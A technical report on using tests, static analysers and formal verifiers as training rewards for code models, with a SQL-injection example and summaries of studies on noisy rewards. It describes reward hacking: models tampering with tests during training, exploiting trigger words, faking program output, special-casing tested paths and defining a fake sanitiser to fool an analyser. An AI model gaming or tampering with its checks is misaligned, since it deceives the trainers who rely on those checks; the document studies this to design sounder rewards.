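# Combining tests, static analysis and formal verification into one training reward for code models

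## What tests, static analysis and formal verification tell a trainer

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. When a language model writes code, a computer can score it automatically by running the program, inspecting it, or trying to prove something about it. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, traces the name to the Tülu 3 training recipe and the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model.

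This report considers three sources of automatic feedback, or signals. A test suite runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A static analyser examines the program's text without running it. A program verifier tries to prove that the program meets a specification, which is a formal statement of what the program must guarantee. A signal's output for one program is its verdict, which may be a pass, a fail, a fraction, a list of warnings, or no answer at all. The reward is the number that training tries to increase, and a designer computes it from one or more verdicts. None of these signals directly measures whether a program is good.

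### One function, three verdicts

The function below, adapted from an example in GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources*, looks up a user by name for a web page. The site's usernames consist of lowercase letters and digits. The function builds a query in SQL, the language programs use to communicate with most databases. It leaves out the step that turns the result into a web page.

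```python
def show_user(request, username):
    with connection.cursor() as cursor:
        cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = '%s'" % username)
        return cursor.fetchone()
```

The value of `username` comes from the visitor's request. Python pastes it between the two single quotation marks and sends the finished text to the database. If the visitor asks for `tom`, all is well. But suppose the visitor sends `tom' or '1'='1`, a string that appears in OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a foundation for software security. The quotation mark after `tom` closes the text early, and the database receives the condition `username = 'tom' or '1'='1'`. That condition holds for every row, so the function returns whichever user comes first in the table. This is an SQL injection. The repair takes one line:

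```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = %s", [username])
```

Now the program passes the value to the database library separately, and the database treats it as data. It searches for a user whose name is the whole odd string and finds no match.

Suppose a test suite for the original function contains two tests. One looks up `alice`, who exists, and checks that the function returns her row. The other looks up `zoe`, who does not exist, and checks that it returns nothing. The function passes both. A third test with the injection string would expose the defect, but no username on the site contains a quotation mark, and a tester thinking about ordinary users has no reason to try one.

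GitHub's static analyser, CodeQL, has a rule for exactly this defect. CodeQL represents the program as a graph of how data moves, and searches for a path from something a visitor controls to a place where the program executes a query. In the original function, Python makes a new string out of the visitor's string, so the visitor's string never reaches the database unchanged. The analyser therefore needs taint tracking, which, as GitHub explains, adds connections wherever one value may derive from another. It reports the path in a warning, which means that it has found a possible flow from input to query, not an attack.

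A verifier needs a specification, which somebody has to write. For this function, it might be a postcondition, a statement that must hold when the function returns: whatever string `username` holds, any command the function has sent to the database has one fixed structure, and the visitor's characters appear in it only inside a single text value. That rules out injection, in which an attacker changes "the overall meaning of the query" (GitHub, *Database query built from user-controlled sources*). *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the verifier then reduces the program and specification to proof obligations, logical claims that it must establish, and passes them to an SMT solver, an automatic prover for logical formulas. For the original function, one obligation is false, so the proof fails. The proof can succeed for the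 repaired function if somebody has also written down what the database library does with its parameters, a description the verifier uses without checking it. Programs with loops usually need proof annotations as well, such as a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop.

### Why the errors differ

A test suite checks a program on only a handful of inputs, while even a function of one string has infinitely many possible inputs. Its typical error is therefore to accept a program that fails on an input it didn't test. Gupta and Joshi report that tests written by people mostly err by accepting bad programs, while in one study tests written by a language model mostly erred by rejecting correct ones.

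A conservative analyser makes the opposite mistake, because it flags whatever it cannot rule out. Suppose a programmer keeps the original query but adds a line above it that returns nothing unless `username` consists entirely of the letters a to z and digits. No quotation mark can now reach the database, so injection is impossible. An analyser whose rules do not cover that check still reports the path from visitor to query. The report is wrong that this function is open to injection, though some engineers would welcome it anyway, since OWASP warns that validated data is not necessarily safe in a query built from strings.

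Analysers also miss things. According to GitHub, CodeQL cannot compute data flow through library functions whose source code is unavailable, and some behaviour cannot be determined until the program runs. GitHub also notes that tracking data through a whole program is less precise than tracking it locally and typically takes significantly more time and memory.

Teaching notes titled *Static Analysis* list what a perfect analyser would do: miss no errors, raise no false alarms and always finish. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, shows that no analyser can do all three for every program. The theorem applies to any property of what programs do when they run, provided some programs have it and others lack it. No procedure can correctly determine, in finite time and for every program, whether the program has that property.

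The lecture slides *22 program analysis* use division by zero to sketch why no analyser can be perfect, and the same argument applies to injection. Someone with a perfect injection analyser could take any program that never touches a database and add an unsafe query after its last step. The new program would execute the query if and only if the original program finishes, so the analyser would reveal whether the original finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

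The theorem rules out an analyser that is both correct and conclusive about every program. It still allows tools that give correct answers about particular programs, even about most of the programs that people write. This is why Møller and Schwartzbach say in *Static Program Analysis* that automated reasoning about software must generally involve approximation. The theorem applies to verifiers too, and they typically fail by leaving a correct program unproved, because the solver reaches its time limit or the proof needs an annotation that nobody has supplied.

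A proof covers every input, which no test suite can offer, but it establishes only what the specification states. Suppose the postcondition above only required the text of the command to begin with `SELECT * FROM users`. The original function would satisfy this for every possible string, and a verifier could prove it, but the function would still be open to injection. Even the stronger postcondition doesn't cover whether the visitor has any right to see the row, or whether the row includes a password. Writing more complete specifications takes real work. In the two collections of verified programs on which Ma and colleagues trained their models, the median specification is 16 lines long for textbook-style programs and 117 lines for tasks drawn from real Python projects.

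### Names for the errors

A false positive, as a reward error, is a bad program that a signal accepts. A false negative is a good program that a signal rejects. Gupta and Joshi define the corresponding rates as conditional probabilities:

```
false-positive rate = P(signal accepts | program is bad)
false-negative rate = P(signal rejects | program is good)
```

The unsafe function that passed its two tests is a false positive, and so is the same function with a proof of the weak postcondition. Both judgements depend on someone having decided what "good" means, which Gupta and Joshi observe is already a choice. If the designer wanted only a function that finds ordinary users by name, the test results were correct.

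Software engineers and people who train models use "false positive" and "false negative" in opposite ways. To an engineer who runs an analyser, a "positive" is a warning, so a false positive is a warning about code that has no defect, and a false negative is a defect that the analyser missed. To someone who trains a model, a "positive" is a reward. If the reward falls when the analyser warns, a false alarm (a warning about harmless code) is a false negative, because a good program loses reward, and a missed defect is a false positive.

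### From verdicts to an update

The language model being trained is called the policy. For each task, the policy writes several programs, called rollouts. The signals check every rollout, the designer's formula combines the results into a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make higher-scoring programs more probable. Errors in a signal therefore affect this adjustment, and the policy can learn to exploit them. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the designer wanted it to measure.

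Most of the experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how well an attempt should go. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout with the others for the same task. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used 16, and for competition programming it relied on predefined test cases to judge the code. If a group contains G rollouts with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

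```
A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)
```

A positive advantage pushes the probability of that program up and a negative one pushes it down. The full objective, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) writes it, averages the following quantity over the group, and training tries to maximise it:

```
min( ρ_i · A_i , clip(ρ_i, 1−ε, 1+ε) · A_i ) − β · KL(policy, reference)
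```

ρ_i is the probability of rollout i under the current policy, divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio far beyond 1 in a single round. The last term is a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of the model.

Suppose the task is the user lookup and the policy produces four programs, two good (A and C) and two bad (B and D). Program A uses the repaired query. Program B pastes the visitor's string into the query. Program C also pastes it, but only after the check for letters and digits. Program D uses the repaired query but misspells the column name, so the database returns an error every time.

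If the two tests are the only signal, with reward 1 for passing both and 0 otherwise, programs A, B and C each get 1 and D gets 0, so the mean is 0.75. The squared distances from the mean are 0.0625 for A, B and C and 0.5625 for D. Their average is 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. A, B and C each get an advantage of 0.25 / 0.433 = +0.58, and D gets −0.75 / 0.433 = −1.73. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) also divides by G inside the root; code that divides by G − 1 would give +0.5 and −1.5. Either way, the program with the injection hole gets the same advantage as the safe one.

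The next table shows the same calculation for a reward from the analyser alone (1 for no warning) and a reward from the verifier alone (1 for a proof of the stronger postcondition). We assume that the analyser does not recognise the check in program C and that the verifier finds a proof whenever one exists.

| Program | Good? | Tests: reward, advantage | Analyser: reward, advantage | Verifier: reward, advantage |
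|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: repaired query | yes | 1, +0.58 | 1, +1.00 | 1, +0.58 |
| B: pasted string | no | 1, +0.58 | 0, −1.00 | 0, −1.73 |
| C: pasted string after a check | yes | 1, +0.58 | 0, −1.00 | 1, +0.58 |
| D: misspelt column | no | 0, −1.73 | 1, +1.00 | 1, +0.58 |

The tests miss the injection. The analyser penalises C for a harmless flow. Both the analyser and the verifier reward a program that never works, because neither the analyser's rule nor the postcondition mentions column names. A perfect reward would give advantages of +1, −1, +1 and −1, but none of the columns matches this pattern.

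The formula gives every token of a program, meaning each word or fragment of a word that the model wrote, the program's single advantage. An analyser's warning points to a line and a verifier's report identifies the obligation that failed, but once a designer reduces these results to one number, the update makes the sound lines of program D less likely along with the misspelt one. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in mathematics. In wrongly answered problems, 51.5% of the reasoning steps were correct, as graded by another language model, but GRPO penalised them anyway.

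The advantages also depend only on differences within the group. Suppose all four programs paste the visitor's string into the query and pass the tests, so each gets a reward of 1. Every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, which leaves the formula undefined. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the usual practice and sets the advantages to zero, while Yu and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator, which gives the same result. The policy learns nothing from this group, and it would learn nothing from four failures either. As *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* points out, equal rewards have this effect however many of the rollouts were wrong.

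Groups with equal rewards are common. Yu and colleagues examined the logs of one GRPO run on mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per group, and found such groups in 58.77% of 16,882 training steps. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. These figures come from a single run on mathematics, so they should not be carried over to code. Equal rewards are clearly a risk when training on proofs too, though. Ma and colleagues note that when an untrained model must write a program together with its proof, nearly every attempt fails and earns the same reward.

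One remedy for empty updates, from *DAPO* (2025), is to keep sampling tasks and discard those whose rollouts all succeed or all fail, until the batch contains only mixed groups. This doesn't help with the four unsafe programs, because their task would be discarded as already mastered. A second signal might separate programs that get the same test results, which is a large part of the case for combining signals. But if all four programs were safe and one drew a false alarm, a group that had previously produced no update would train the policy to avoid good code. Even a small penalty can have a large effect, because the formula divides by the spread of the rewards. Rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.99 give the same advantages as 1, 1, 1 and 0.

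The three signals compare roughly as follows.

| Signal | What it covers | Typical direction of error | Form of verdict | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | The inputs that the suite runs | False positives: bad programs that fail only on other inputs | Pass or fail, or the fraction of tests passed | Usually low per run; good tests take effort to write |
| Static analysis | Possible behaviours, for the defects its rules describe | False alarms if it is conservative; false positives for defects outside its rules | A list of warnings, often with a location or path | Low within one function, much higher across a whole program |
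| Formal verification | All inputs, for the properties in the specification | False positives if the specification is weak; false negatives if the verifier finds no proof | Proved or not proved, with the failed obligations, or no answer | High: a specification, often annotations, and solver time |

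## Preparing tests as a reward and estimating what their errors do

Two early systems, CodeRL (2022) and RLTF (2023), trained code models with rewards from tests. Anyone who does the same has to decide how to turn test results into one number, whether the model may see the tests, and who or what should write them. These decisions affect how often the reward is wrong and in which direction.

### Scoring, hiding and writing the tests

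The strictest rule gives a program 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. A more generous rule gives it the fraction of tests it passes. Suppose a task has three tests and the policy's four rollouts pass three, two, two and none of them. The two rules then produce these rewards and GRPO advantages:

| Tests passed | All or nothing: reward, advantage | Fraction passed: reward, advantage |
|---|---|---|
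| 3 of 3 | 1, +1.73 | 1, +1.15 |
| 2 of 3 | 0, −0.58 | 0.67, +0.23 |
| 2 of 3 | 0, −0.58 | 0.67, +0.23 |
| 0 of 3 | 0, −0.58 | 0, −1.61 |

Under the fraction rule, training makes the two programs with a failing test more likely, because their rewards are above the group's average. A designer may want this early in training. If the best rollout passed only two tests, the strict rule would give every program 0 and the policy would learn nothing, while the fraction rule would still favour the better attempts. But partial credit doesn't always reflect progress. In the user-lookup task from the previous section, a function that always returns nothing passes the test for the missing user `zoe` and earns half the reward.

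If the policy can see the tests, it can write code that handles only the inputs they use. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) confirms that visible tests produce false positives on short problems in the style of HumanEval, a standard set of Python exercises. It recommends stress-testing any reward checker before training, since the checker is software and has bugs of its own. A policy that shares an environment with its tests may also be able to alter them or the program that reports their results. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which two of eight models learned to do this during training without first seeing examples. Tampering makes the results worthless as a reward, so the trainer should grade each program with a clean copy of the tests, stored and run where the policy cannot modify files.

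Hiding the tests causes a different problem, because a hidden test may require something that the task never mentions. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from DVC, a data-versioning tool. The policy has to fix a problem that a user reported in an issue. The hidden test calls a private method that the issue never names, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another task, adding one sentence to the description raised a model's success from zero to seven of eight attempts.

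A program can generate hundreds of tests, far more than people usually write. Extra tests catch more bad programs, but each one may also wrongly fail a correct program. If each of 100 generated tests had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the strict rule would reject 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, of correct programs. Under the fraction rule, correct programs would lose 1% of the reward on average. In practice such mistakes overlap, so the strict rule would reject fewer than 63%, but a designer who adds tests in bulk should not assume that they are all sound.

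A simple precaution is to run every generated test on a reference solution and discard the test if the reference fails. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked a language model to write tests that would repair weak suites, and 61.9% of the new tests failed on the reference fix. This check still misses some faulty tests, such as the DVC test, which passes on its reference fix but rejects other correct fixes.

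### What random errors do

Suppose a test suite makes its mistakes at random, so that every bad program has the same chance of passing and every good program has the same chance of failing. Write a for the false-positive rate, b for the false-negative rate and r* for the true reward, which is 1 for a good program and 0 for a bad one. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the expected reward is:

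```
bad program  (r* = 0):   a
good program (r* = 1):   1 − b

both cases in one line:  a + J · r*,   where J = 1 − a − b
```

Setting r* to 0 or 1 in the last line gives the two cases. Statisticians call J Youden's index. A perfect suite has J = 1, and a suite that passes good and bad programs equally often has J = 0.

If a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, then J = 0.7. When 30% of the policy's programs are good, the average reward is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.41. If training raises that share by 20 percentage points, to 50%, the average reward rises by only 0.14, to 0.55.

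The term a is a floor that every program receives. Subtracting the group's mean cancels the floor, as Gupta and Joshi explain, so a good program leads a bad one by J instead of by 1. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the lead again. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that in large groups the average advantage of good programs exceeds that of bad ones by

```
J / sqrt( q · (1 − q) )
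```

where q is the share of programs that the tests accept. In the example q is 0.41, which gives 0.7 / 0.492 = 1.42. Perfect tests would accept 30% of the programs and give 1 / 0.458 = 2.18. The errors have removed about a third of the useful push.

The formula also implies that, on average, good programs gain probability when J is positive, training favors neither good nor bad programs when J is zero, and training makes the policy worse when J is negative. Rad and colleagues predict that when J is positive, random errors slow learning but do not change its end point.

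They tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, using 10,239 Python problems. They ran each problem's tests and then altered the verdicts at random, at chosen rates. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 training steps, with eight rollouts per group and no KL penalty. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems at the first attempt. Afterwards it solved the following shares:

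| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |

The change of direction occurs where the theory predicts. The claim about where training ends has weaker support, because every noisy run finished below the clean one and the experiment stopped too early to show whether they would catch up. With a KL penalty they might never catch up, because by Rad and colleagues' analysis the policy then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and that point depends on J.

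The two rows with J = 0.3 show that J does not fully determine the result, since the suite with only false positives did worse than the suite with only false negatives. Rad and colleagues present this as support for their theory's long-run rates, but those rates favour the suite with only false positives. In their theory, the share of bad programs eventually shrinks like 1/t² when there are no false negatives and like 1/t when there are.

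The formula for the difference in advantage explains this better. With 12.8% of programs good, the suite with false negatives accepts about 4% of all programs and the suite with false positives accepts about 74%. A pass is rare in the first case, so it scores well above the group's average. If all tasks were equally hard, the predicted differences at the start of training would be 1.56 and 0.68. In groups of eight, which often contain no accepted program, they become roughly 0.75 and 0.60. So early in training, the model should learn somewhat more from a suite that is too strict than from one that is too lenient by the same amount.

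Random errors can also cluster. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied this with MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with three tests each, and rewarded the fraction of tests passed. The results for one task form a grid with a row for each rollout and a column for each test. The researchers inverted results with probability p in four ways: one cell, one row, one column or the whole grid at a time. They drew new errors each time a task came up again.

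With p at 10%, the final validation scores of Qwen3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, were:

| Errors | Runs | Final validation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.884 |
| Entire grid | 6 | 0.883 |
| Whole columns | 2 | 0.881 |
| Whole rows | 2 | 0.863 |
| Single cells | 2 | 0.852 |

Two runs per setting are too few to trust the exact differences, but it is clear why entire-grid errors would do little harm. Inverting every result turns each reward r into 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every advantage without changing its size. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the true one. At p = 0.2, the policy gets an average of four correct updates for every reversed one. An error in a single row, by contrast, changes how one program compares with the others in its group.

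With entire-grid errors, the average of two late evaluations stayed within 1 point of the clean score of 0.890 up to p = 0.2 and was 2.0 points below it at p = 0.3. The loss was substantial at p = 0.4 and above. The uncertainty is larger than these differences, though. At p = 0.2, the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, and all the scores come from the same 90 validation problems. Plesner and colleagues say they have not established a general tolerance threshold.

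They also replaced test execution with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter predictor and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 with the real tests. Each predictor had one run, and the two differ in both the number and kinds of mistakes they make, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered.

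### Errors that repeat

A real test suite normally returns the same result every time it runs on the same program. The lookup function with the injection vulnerability passes its two tests from the first training step to the last, so averaging the results will not reveal the vulnerability.

Suppose half of a policy's programs for some task are good, and the rest are divided equally among five wrong programs, one of which passes the tests. One bad program in five passes, so a = 0.2, b = 0 and J = 0.8. Four of the wrong programs never receive any reward and the fifth always receives the full reward, so training removes only the four. If the good programs and the accepted wrong one grow in proportion, the policy ends up writing good programs 83% of the time and the wrong one 17% of the time. Random errors at the same rate would only slow learning.

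Every program now earns 1, so the task produces no further updates. The average reward has risen from 0.6 to 1, the false-positive rate from 20% to 100%, and J has fallen to 0, although the tests have not changed. A value of J measured before training describes only the programs that the untrained policy writes.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately added repeating errors to a perfect checker for sums of decimal numbers, and used it to train models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, the models learned to avoid that format and ended up performing about as well as with the perfect checker. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed the models. One learned to answer in Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive English words that caused the language detector to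 make mistakes.

Gupta and Joshi report that false positives lowered the model's final success rate, which was 85.6% with the perfect checker. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word and stopped improving too early, ending at 64.3%, though most of its arithmetic stayed sound. When the checker accepted any answer containing "python", the model learned to write something that looked like Python code and make up its output, and its success rate ended at 0.6%.

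Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a measure that they call conditional advantage. Take all the answers that contain a trigger t, work out the advantage A* that each would have had under a perfect checker, and average:

```
C(t) = average of A*_i over the answers i that contain t
```

The value is positive when answers with the trigger are better than the rest and negative when they are worse. The team repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. Common phrases with a negative value tended to make training collapse, while those with a positive value led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative value mostly disappeared before they did harm, but rare ones with a positive value could still spread.

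The initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. One checker accepted any answer within a certain distance of the correct one, in either direction. A second accepted errors in only one direction, which was half the first checker's range of wrong answers, yet training with it went worse. Egashira and colleagues suggest that it pushed the models towards systematic over- or underestimation. Using the perfect checker at every tenth step mostly prevented the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step.

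These are invented errors in arithmetic, and real test suites may not contain anything as easy to learn as a magic word. Gupta and Joshi call a repeating false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. They conclude from their 58 studies that exploitability matters more than the error rate. They acknowledge that their evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that train a policy use a Qwen model and most of the tasks are mathematical.

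### Training on a leaky test suite

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested how ordinary gaps in a widely used test suite affect training. (Chuyifei Zhang did not co-write the study that supplied the DVC example.) The experiment compared two rewards for the same MBPP tasks. One used the original tests, about three per task. The other replaced them with the extra tests from MBPP+, an extension with about 105 generated tests per task. In both cases, a program had to pass every test in the set to receive any reward.

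Everything else stayed the same. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 tasks for 400 steps, using five random seeds for each reward. The evaluation covered 292 MBPP and HumanEval tasks outside the training set and always used the extra tests. Zhang registered the main analysis in advance, including the rule that a loss of less than 1.5 points would count as acceptable.

The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but did not measurably damage the policy. On the held-out tasks, models trained on the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher than those trained on the original tests, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74.

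Training improved the models by only 1.6 to 2.9 points over their starting level, depending on the benchmark and the reward. With a margin of 1.5 points, the weak tests could therefore have removed half or more of that gain and still been judged harmless. The interval is tighter than the margin, but its upper end would still be a sizeable share of the gain.

A program that passes the original tests and fails an extra one may still be correct, because the extra tests have defects too. Treating the larger suite as the truth will therefore overestimate the smaller suite's errors. Zhang classified all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed an extra test under written rules and found that 47.57% were wrong, with a 95% interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. In the remaining cases, an extra test rejected correct code, used an input the task didn't allow or relied on an unstated convention, or the program ran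 out of time. The share judged wrong had been 68.84% under the first version of the rules, and it fell as Zhang found more defects in the extra tests.

The policy didn't seem to learn to exploit the gaps in the tests. False positives made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the noise. Likewise, in the example with five wrong programs, the accepted wrong program stays at one sixth of the rewarded programs throughout. Zhang also sampled from untrained models. In 9 of 11 recurring cases, the characteristic wrong output was already present, and it was at least as common among the programs that slipped through as it was after training. The weak tests had preserved mistakes the models already made. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so training in those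 groups encouraged only programs that failed the extra tests.

Zhang could also predict before training which tasks would produce false positives. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and ran both test suites on them. A task's leakiness is the fraction of programs passing the original tests that fail the extra ones. If ten of the 16 pass the original tests and four of those ten fail an extra test, the leakiness is 0.4. Across tasks, leakiness had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives among the programs rewarded during training. On tasks that the audit marked as leaky, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false positives, against 2.1% on the others. Fixing the tests of 18 tasks would remove about half of the false positives, although for some of these tasks the faulty tests are the extra ones.

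Two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, showed the same pattern. Of their false positives, 45.37% and 62.78% respectively were truly wrong, though the Llama audit was less thorough. Effects on individual held-out tasks did not replicate. On the held-out tasks the audit marked as leaky, the original tests left the earlier model 1.60 points behind, but the difference had the opposite sign for deepseek-coder.

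The study used models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on short exercises for 400 steps. Zhang extended the runs to 800 steps for the two other models and again found no increase in false positives, though the test could easily have missed an increase for the Llama model. A larger model on longer tasks has more ways to satisfy a weak test suite, and the experiment cannot show whether it would find them.

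### Wrong verdicts on real repositories

In larger software projects, the policy typically has to write a patch, a set of changes that resolves an issue, and the reward comes from tests the project's developers wrote for their own fix. Rajan measured how often such tests accept a patch that behaves differently from the reference fix. A language model tried to write such patches for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of GitHub issues screened by people. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on an average of 57.8% over three runs. In R2E-Gym, a collection meant for training, the tests accepted such a patch for between 2 and 4 of 16 tasks.

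An earlier version of this audit reported 25 to 28.5%, and both Zhang and Gupta and Joshi quote figures from it. The SWE-bench figure fell because Rajan compared every accepted patch with the reference fix and found that, in three of the 14 tasks that had seemed vulnerable, the only patches to pass were that fix or a trivial variant. The new figures still include differences in behaviour that may be harmless. Claude Sonnet 4 found a patch that behaved differently on an input the issue describes for only 8.2% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 21.8%.

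An attacker's success rate gives a rough upper limit on what a policy might learn to do, but it doesn't measure the share of bad patches in ordinary training data. Rajan examined that separately, using 873 attempts that had passed their tests, taken from the data behind an open coding agent. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference fix on a case that the issue describes. A language model reviewed those differences and classified 6.9% of the 873 attempts as wrong fixes. That share ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on which model reviewed them, and no person checked the labels. One wrong patch contained a special case for the exact path that the test checks.

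Rajan recommends running the tests, where possible, to settle every question that comes up in repairing weak ones. A useful new test must pass on the reference fix and fail on the wrong patch. When a language model instead judged whether new tests would block particular wrong patches, 30 of the 61 positive verdicts that could be checked by execution were wrong. With both checks in place, the repair process produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the same agent's data.

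Zhang and colleagues checked SWE-Gym, another collection of training tasks from GitHub, for tests that reject correct fixes and tests that pass wrong ones. Two language models judged each relevant assertion (a single condition that a test checks). A suspect assertion counted as an error only if it rejected an alternative fix that the models had written, run and considered reasonable. By this standard, 55% of 2,001 tasks had a test that rejects a correct fix. On a cleaned subset, at least 26.1% of the patches that passed were wrong. Human review was limited to two of the researchers, who checked 45 of the suspect assertions and agreed that 33 required something the task left open.

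Tests that wrongly rejected correct fixes were concentrated in tasks that looked hard. In a sample of the original collection, 74% of the tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved had such a test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Dropping the unsolved tasks, as trainers often do, did not improve results. Those tasks had almost never produced an update, since all their rollouts earned 0. Flawed tasks that the model sometimes solves do more harm, because they reward only correct fixes that happen to match an unstated detail. They supplied about a fifth of the groups that produced an update.

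Zhang and colleagues then repaired tasks by adding the missing requirement to the description, or removed them if that didn't work. They trained the same model on 512 original tasks and on 512 audited tasks of matched difficulty, with three seeds each. Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro, a similar benchmark. Only 42 of the audited tasks had a repaired description, so most of the gain must come from replacing bad tasks with sound ones.

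This seems to conflict with the experiment in which false positives did more harm than false negatives at equal J. But Rad and colleagues rejected good programs at random, which weakens the signal without favouring any kind of program. A test that requires an unmentioned method name rejects every correct program that uses a different one, which trains the policy to guess.

Zhang and colleagues added 493 tests to 143 of the audited tasks to catch false positives. The new tests caught about a quarter of the known ones and lowered the training reward on those tasks by 13 points, but scores on held-out tasks didn't change detectably, much as in the MBPP experiment. This is only weak evidence that false positives are harmless, because about three quarters of the known ones remained. In these two experiments, the measurable improvement in code came from removing tests that reject correct fixes,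 while stricter tests mainly made the training reward more accurate.

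## Preparing static analysis as a reward

Before using a static analyser as a reward, a trainer has to choose which checks to run, turn a list of warnings into a number, and find out how often the warnings are wrong.

### From parsing to taint analysis

Parsing is the check that takes the least compute. A parser tries to turn the program's text into a syntax tree, which records how the statements and expressions fit together, and it fails if the text breaks the language's grammar. All four versions of the user lookup in the first section parse, including the one with the misspelt column.

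A type checker examines what kind of value each expression produces. It reports an error if, for example, a function declared to return text returns a number. Java's compiler does this for every program, while Python requires separate tools such as mypy, which depend on annotations that programmers may not write. Type checking would not catch the injection, because the visitor's string and the finished query are both text.

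Lint rules look for suspicious patterns. Pylint, a general tool for Python, reports undefined names, unreachable code, unused variables and style problems. Bandit and Semgrep can look for security problems. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) explains that Bandit runs its checks on the syntax tree, and Semgrep applies rules that follow the syntax of the source code. Bandit has a rule for SQL commands built from pieces of text. The rule matches the original lookup, but it would also match the same line if `username` were a constant, because it doesn't check where the value came from.

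Taint analysis considers where the value came from. It needs a list of sources, where untrusted data enters the program, and a list of sinks, the operations that such data could make dangerous. It also needs a list of sanitisers, functions that make the data safe. In the version below, the programmer has written a sanitiser that keeps only lowercase letters and digits.

```python
ALLOWED = "abcdefghijklmnopqrstuvwxyz0123456789"

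def clean(text):
    return "".join(c for c in text if c in ALLOWED)

def show_user(request):
    username = request.GET["username"]
    name = clean(username)
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = '%s'" % name
    with connection.cursor() as cursor:
        cursor.execute(query)
        return cursor.fetchone()
```

An analyser that does not recognise `clean` as a sanitiser proceeds as follows:

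1. `request.GET["username"]` is a source, so the analyser marks `username` as tainted.
2. The result of `clean` consists of characters from `username`, so `name` is tainted too.
3. The `%` operator copies `name` into a longer string, which makes `query` tainted.
4. `cursor.execute` is a sink and its first argument is tainted, so the analyser reports the path from the request to the query.

This is a false alarm, because the function turns `tom' or '1'='1` into `tomor11` and the database just looks for a user with that name. The repaired query from the first section passes the visitor's string to `execute` only in the separate list of parameters, which the rule doesn't treat as a sink, so there is no warning.

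An engineer would normally add `clean` to the list of sanitisers. This is risky in training because the policy writes the code. If the analyser trusts any function called `clean`, the policy can define one that returns its input unchanged. The trainer should list only functions in files that the policy cannot edit.

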